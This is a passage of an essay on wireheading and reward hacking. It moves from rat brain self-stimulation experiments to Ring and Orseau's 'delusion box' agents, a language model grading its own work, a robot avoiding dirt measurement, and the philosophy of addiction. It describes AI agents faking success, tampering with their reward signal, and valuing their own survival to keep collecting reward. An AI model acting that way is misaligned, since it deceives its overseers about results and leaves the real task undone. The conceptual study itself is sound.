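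James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains at McGill University in the early 1950s. According to a memoir of Olds from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), they had planned to study a region that controls sleep, but a rat kept going back to the place where they had stimulated it. They then let rats stimulate themselves, in an experiment reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954). According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, for three hours pressing a lever sent a brief current to the electrode, and for another half hour it did nothing. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, pressed far more when the current was on. At other sites the current made no difference, or the rats avoided it.

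Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reviewed the work that followed. Without any current, a rat pressed the pedal about 25 times in its first hour and at most about five times an hour after that. With an electrode in the best place, it could press 7,000 times an hour. To test whether this was only a compulsion brought on by a small box, Olds had rats run through a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run of the day, before any stimulation that day, took over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth. Rats also crossed a floor that gave them painful shocks, and they endured stronger shocks than rats that hadn't eaten for a day would endure for food.

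One rat with an electrode in its brain pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate. Whether a rat kept up its rate depended on where the electrode was. Another rat, with its electrode further forward, pressed 1,000 times in a one-hour session but only 1,000 times in total when it had a whole day.

Wireheading, named after the wire in the rat's head, is a form of reward tampering in which an agent gets reward by controlling the reward signal directly. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) studies a version in which a language model grades its own work and receives the grade as its reward, so it can get more reward just by grading generously.

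The rats may not have been hacking anything. If the researchers decided what the current was for, its purpose was to show which parts of the brain are rewarding, and a rat that pressed the lever all night served that purpose very well. Olds thought the current excited the same cells that normally respond to rewards such as food and sex. If the standard is the biological function of those cells, the rat failed it, but a rat is no more obliged to fulfill that function than the couple who use contraception are.

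### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describe a formal counterpart of the rat's lever. Everything their agent observes passes through a "delusion box". The box initially leaves the observations unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace them with any others. Ring and Orseau compare four idealised agents that maximise different things.

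| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward contained in its observations | Makes it output the highest reward |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal soon, judging by its observations | Makes it output the signs of success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Makes it output something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out mistaken models of its environment | Doesn't use it consistently |

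The argument about the first agent is a short calculation. Let P be the probability it gives to there being a box, and r the average reward it expects without using one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P, because the box pays 1 if it exists. Not using it is worth at most

P × r + (1 − P) × 1,

which generously assumes that the agent would earn full reward in a world with no box. The first amount is larger once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). An agent that expects half the maximum reward from honest work will therefore use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that there is one. If honest work already earns 0.9, it may hold out until it is about 91 percent sure.

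The goal-seeking agent prefers the box when faking success is quicker than achieving it. Each extra step halves the goal's value, so if faking takes two steps and the real work takes five, a one-in-eight chance that faking works is enough.

The knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the box because it wrote the program that the box runs. The output teaches it nothing about the rest of the world and blocks observations that would. Ring and Orseau conclude that this kind of agent may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence. But their result depends on choosing an agent whose only goal is to learn, and such an agent may not do other things people need, such as cleaning a kitchen.

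Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent to a drug user, except that the agent can still reason and receive information. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they observe, which blinds them to the world and, Ring and Orseau suggest, makes them more like human users. If something in the environment can alter the agent's code, then under certain simple conditions the reward-seeking agent's best policy is the same as that of an agent that seeks only to survive, because it must stay intact to keep collecting reward. Heroin users, by contrast, often risk an overdose.

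All these agents maximise what they observe. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes that an agent should instead value states of the world, as represented in its own model. For example, a woman who wants her sister to recover from an operation won't be satisfied by a hospital letter she forged. The paper acknowledges that such an agent needs an accurate model, but notes that a bad one causes simpler disasters, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training with reward needn't produce an agent that seeks reward.

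Ring and Orseau call the box a shortcut that the agent's designers didn't want. If the designers' wishes are the standard, an agent that uses the box is hacking its reward under the thin version, as the boat does. Heroin users have no designers, so any standard they fail must come from somewhere else.

### One drug and three addicts

Heroin can make someone feel warm and content when nothing in his life is going well. If such feelings evolved to draw people towards food, safety and company, the drug defeats that function. But he has no duty to serve it, just as people who use contraception have no duty to serve the evolutionary function of sex.

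Judging drug use by what the user wants at the moment leads to the opposite conclusion. He wants the feeling and gets it, so by this standard almost no drug user has failed, even one who is in tears about what he is doing.

His considered judgement is a better candidate, and it can differ between people who take the same drug and get the same feeling from it. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, distinguished wanting something from wanting to be moved by a particular desire. Wanting heroin is a first-order desire. He called wanting that desire to determine what one does, or wanting it not to, a second-order volition.

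Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain. He wants to act on the second desire, but his craving moves him to take the drug anyway. The willing addict is glad to be moved by his craving. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, he would do whatever was necessary to get it back if it faded. A third addict, the wanton, may also have conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Frankfurt put young children and animals in this group, which would include Olds's rats.

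When Frankfurt's three addicts inject the same dose, the unwilling addict fails his own standard, the willing addict meets his, and the wanton has no standard. But Frankfurt was writing about free will, not rewards, and failing one's own standard isn't always reward hacking.

Suppose Paul wants to give up heroin because it costs him most of his wages. Owen wants to give it up because he thinks he should feel content when he has looked after his family, and heroin makes him content when he hasn't. Both act against their own judgement when they inject. But Paul doesn't object to the feeling, so he is breaking a resolution, like a dieter who eats cake, rather than reward hacking. Only Owen has a view about what contentment is for, and heroin makes him content without serving that purpose. If he has authority over what his own feelings are for, he is reward hacking under both versions of the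 definition.

Owen may still not be to blame. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, notes that neither of Frankfurt's addicts controls what he does, but that Frankfurt excused the unwilling one because taking the drug doesn't express who he is. The pupil who missed the lesson about working alone also had a good excuse, but it didn't make his mark more accurate.

### Wanting and liking

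These examples assume that a person keeps taking a drug because it rewards him. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, have argued since 1993 that this is often wrong about addiction. They explain in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024) that brain systems that use the chemical dopamine produce "wanting" for a drug but not the pleasure of taking it. In some people, repeated use makes these systems more sensitive for a long time. These people want the drug more and more but like it no better than before, and perhaps less.

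*The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* distinguishes ordinary wanting, which has a goal that the person could state, from "wanting" in quotation marks, which is an urge set off mainly by cues, such as the sight of a syringe. The two can conflict, as in the unwilling addict. Some direct evidence indicates that wanting and liking are separate. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, when researchers blocked or reduced dopamine, people reported less desire for more cocaine, heroin or food but rated the pleasure as highly as before.

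Heroin is one of the drugs for which the theory is most disputed. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) discuss a brain-imaging study in which a dose of heroin made addicted people euphoric without any measurable effect on dopamine. A second study by the same group had the same result. Robinson and Berridge reply that these people had taken methadone, another opioid, only a day earlier, which could mask the effect. Other studies found that morphine and a related drug do release dopamine in people who aren't dependent on opioids. Morphine changed the imaging signal by only 8 or 9 percent, but they argue that the method is so insensitive that this could mean a roughly fivefold increase in dopamine. They accept that nobody has yet shown that heroin itself raises dopamine in humans.

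The theory is meant to explain addiction only in people who relapse long after withdrawal has ended, despite a sincere decision to stop and without expecting much enjoyment. Many people take opioids to relieve withdrawal or distress, or to fit in, and never become addicted in this sense.

Such a person is a poor example of reward hacking if the reward is pleasure, because he hardly gets any. He would fit the definition if his reward were whatever makes him repeat the act, but then an addict who hated every dose would still be getting a reward, which stretches the word a long way. It seems better to say that he may have been hacking a reward in the early months, when the drug felt good, and that he now has a craving left over. The same doubt applies to the rats, because how hard they worked for the current doesn't show how much they enjoyed it.

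### Checking the detergent

A man feels bad whenever he thinks about the tax return he has to do, so he starts a television series. While he is watching, he doesn't think about the return. Each time an episode ends, he feels a little worse about the lost time, which gives him a reason to start the next one.

Watching television to avoid thinking is arguably not reward hacking. A heroin user produces a good feeling without the achievement that should go with it, whereas the television watcher produces no false sense of success. He only avoids the thinking that would lead him to realize he is failing, and that thinking still works well when he does it.

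A cleaning robot can do the same thing. Suppose it measures accurately how dirty a room is, but only while cleaning. It can also spend its time checking whether it has enough detergent. If a check could last forever, the robot would do best in the short term by starting one and freezing. If checks have to be quick, it can do one after another.

Suppose the room has ten patches of dirt. Each minute of cleaning removes one patch, and the robot then loses a point for each patch that remains. It therefore loses 9 + 8 + 7 and so on down to 0, or 45 points, while cleaning the whole room, and nothing after that. Checking the detergent uses battery power, for which the robot loses one point a minute. Over the next ten minutes, the robot loses 45 points by cleaning and only 10 by checking. Over an hour, it loses 45 by cleaning and 60 by checking. A robot that plans an hour ahead will therefore clean,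 but one that plans ten minutes ahead will check the detergent, face the same choice ten minutes later, and check it again.

The detergent-checking robot takes no measurement, so it has no false result. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a different case, in which a robot shuts off its own vision so that it sees no mess. That robot's measurement still runs and gives a false result.

But a missing result can also raise a score. Suppose a student skips an exam he expects to fail. He gains nothing if the school counts a missed exam as zero, but if it leaves missed exams out of his average, he keeps a higher average than he would have earned. Martin's law school gained in the same way when it moved its weakest students into a programme that the magazine didn't count. The robot's scoring rule also treats an unmeasured room as clean. The fault lies in the rule about when to measure dirt,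 even if the measure itself is faultless.

The thin version covers the robot if avoiding a penalty counts as a reward. It should, since a lower tax bill and staying out of trouble have already counted as rewards. The robot avoids losing points in a way that leaves the room dirty, although the points were meant to get the room clean. The full version probably excludes the robot, for the same reason as the boat.

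The man gets relief without doing his tax return. If he agrees that the bad feeling is there to get him to do it, both versions cover him. They don't cover everyone who watches television to avoid thinking. A widow who watches a whole series in the week after the funeral may also be keeping painful thoughts away, but her grief isn't a reminder of a task she is putting off, and she may be right to want a rest from it.

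The designers could fix the robot by measuring the room every minute, whatever the robot was doing. People find it harder to arrange such regular checks for themselves, though a streaming service's "Are you still watching?" message may unintentionally serve as one.

### Authority over oneself

The verdicts on Owen and on the man with the tax return both depend on giving a person's considered judgement authority over his other wishes. One could object that a desire about one's desires is still only a desire, so it shouldn't automatically outrank a craving. The best answer is probably that a person reaches a considered judgement by weighing the craving along with the children, the money and everything else, whereas he can have a craving without weighing anything.

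It doesn't follow that Owen's judgement is the whole person. If it were, the craving would be something that happened to him, and he wouldn't have hacked anything. McDonald makes a related complaint that the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's account of agency leaves too little room for people to be responsible for acting wrongly or imprudently.

Authority over oneself is also peculiar because the person bound by the standard can withdraw it. Unlike a pupil, who can't excuse himself from his teacher's standard, an addict who resolves to stop can change his mind. Suppose he gives his sister his bank card on Monday and asks for it back on Friday. If his latest decision always counted, she would have to return it, and his resolution would have bound him only as long as he felt like keeping it.

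Changes of mind like this are predictable. Acuff, MacKillop and Murphy (2023), in *A contextualized reinforcer pathology approach to addiction*, describe evidence that a delayed reward loses value steeply at first and then more slowly. A simple formula with this shape divides a reward's full value by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Suppose Friday's heroin is worth 50 and a visit from his son the following Monday is worth 100. Ten days before the Friday, the heroin is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the visit 100/14, or about 7.1, so he prefers the visit. On Friday evening, the heroin is worth 50 and the visit 100/4, or 25, so he prefers the heroin, even though only the delays have changed.

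This also weakens an old argument that addiction must be compulsive. Heyman (2017) traces it to Socrates' view that nobody willingly chooses what he thinks is worse. On that view, addicts who want to abstain but relapse can't be choosing to relapse. But a man whose preference reverses on Friday night is choosing what he then thinks is better.

The sister has good reason to trust his earlier judgement because he made it when neither reward was close enough to distort the comparison, not because it came first. She should give him the card on Friday only if he has a reason that he would also have accepted on Monday, such as his rent being due.

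A considered judgement can be stable and still depend on where someone lives. Acuff and colleagues argue that a drug's value to a person depends partly on what else is available. In one example, the local park closes, college costs too much, the roads are bad for cycling, and alcohol is cheap and sociable. Someone in that town could think carefully about his drinking and approve of it, but disapprove if the park reopened. His first judgement may have been sound for the choices he had, and he wasn't failing by his own standard, though the town may have offered him too few good alternatives.

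The man watching television has a different problem, because the series keeps him from judging how he is spending the evening. At eleven at night he has no opinion about it. To say he is failing by his own standard, we have to mean that he would disapprove if he stopped to think. We can guess this easily, since he knew what he thought at six o'clock. It would be much harder to guess what someone would think about a question they had avoided for twenty years.

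A drug can also change the person who does the judging. Suppose Owen keeps taking heroin and after a few years becomes a willing addict, who sincerely believes that contentment is worth having wherever it comes from. He isn't hacking anything by his present standard, much as Helen's law school couldn't fail its own aims once it had adopted the magazine's. Disregarding his new opinion because the drug produced it would also mean disregarding the opinion of a woman who recovers from depression with medication, since she too approves of the drug with a mind that it has changed. Most people take her word for it. She can probably describe the drug's drawbacks, and would stop taking it if the side effects became bad enough. If Owen could do the same, it would be hard to explain why his approval should count for less than hers.
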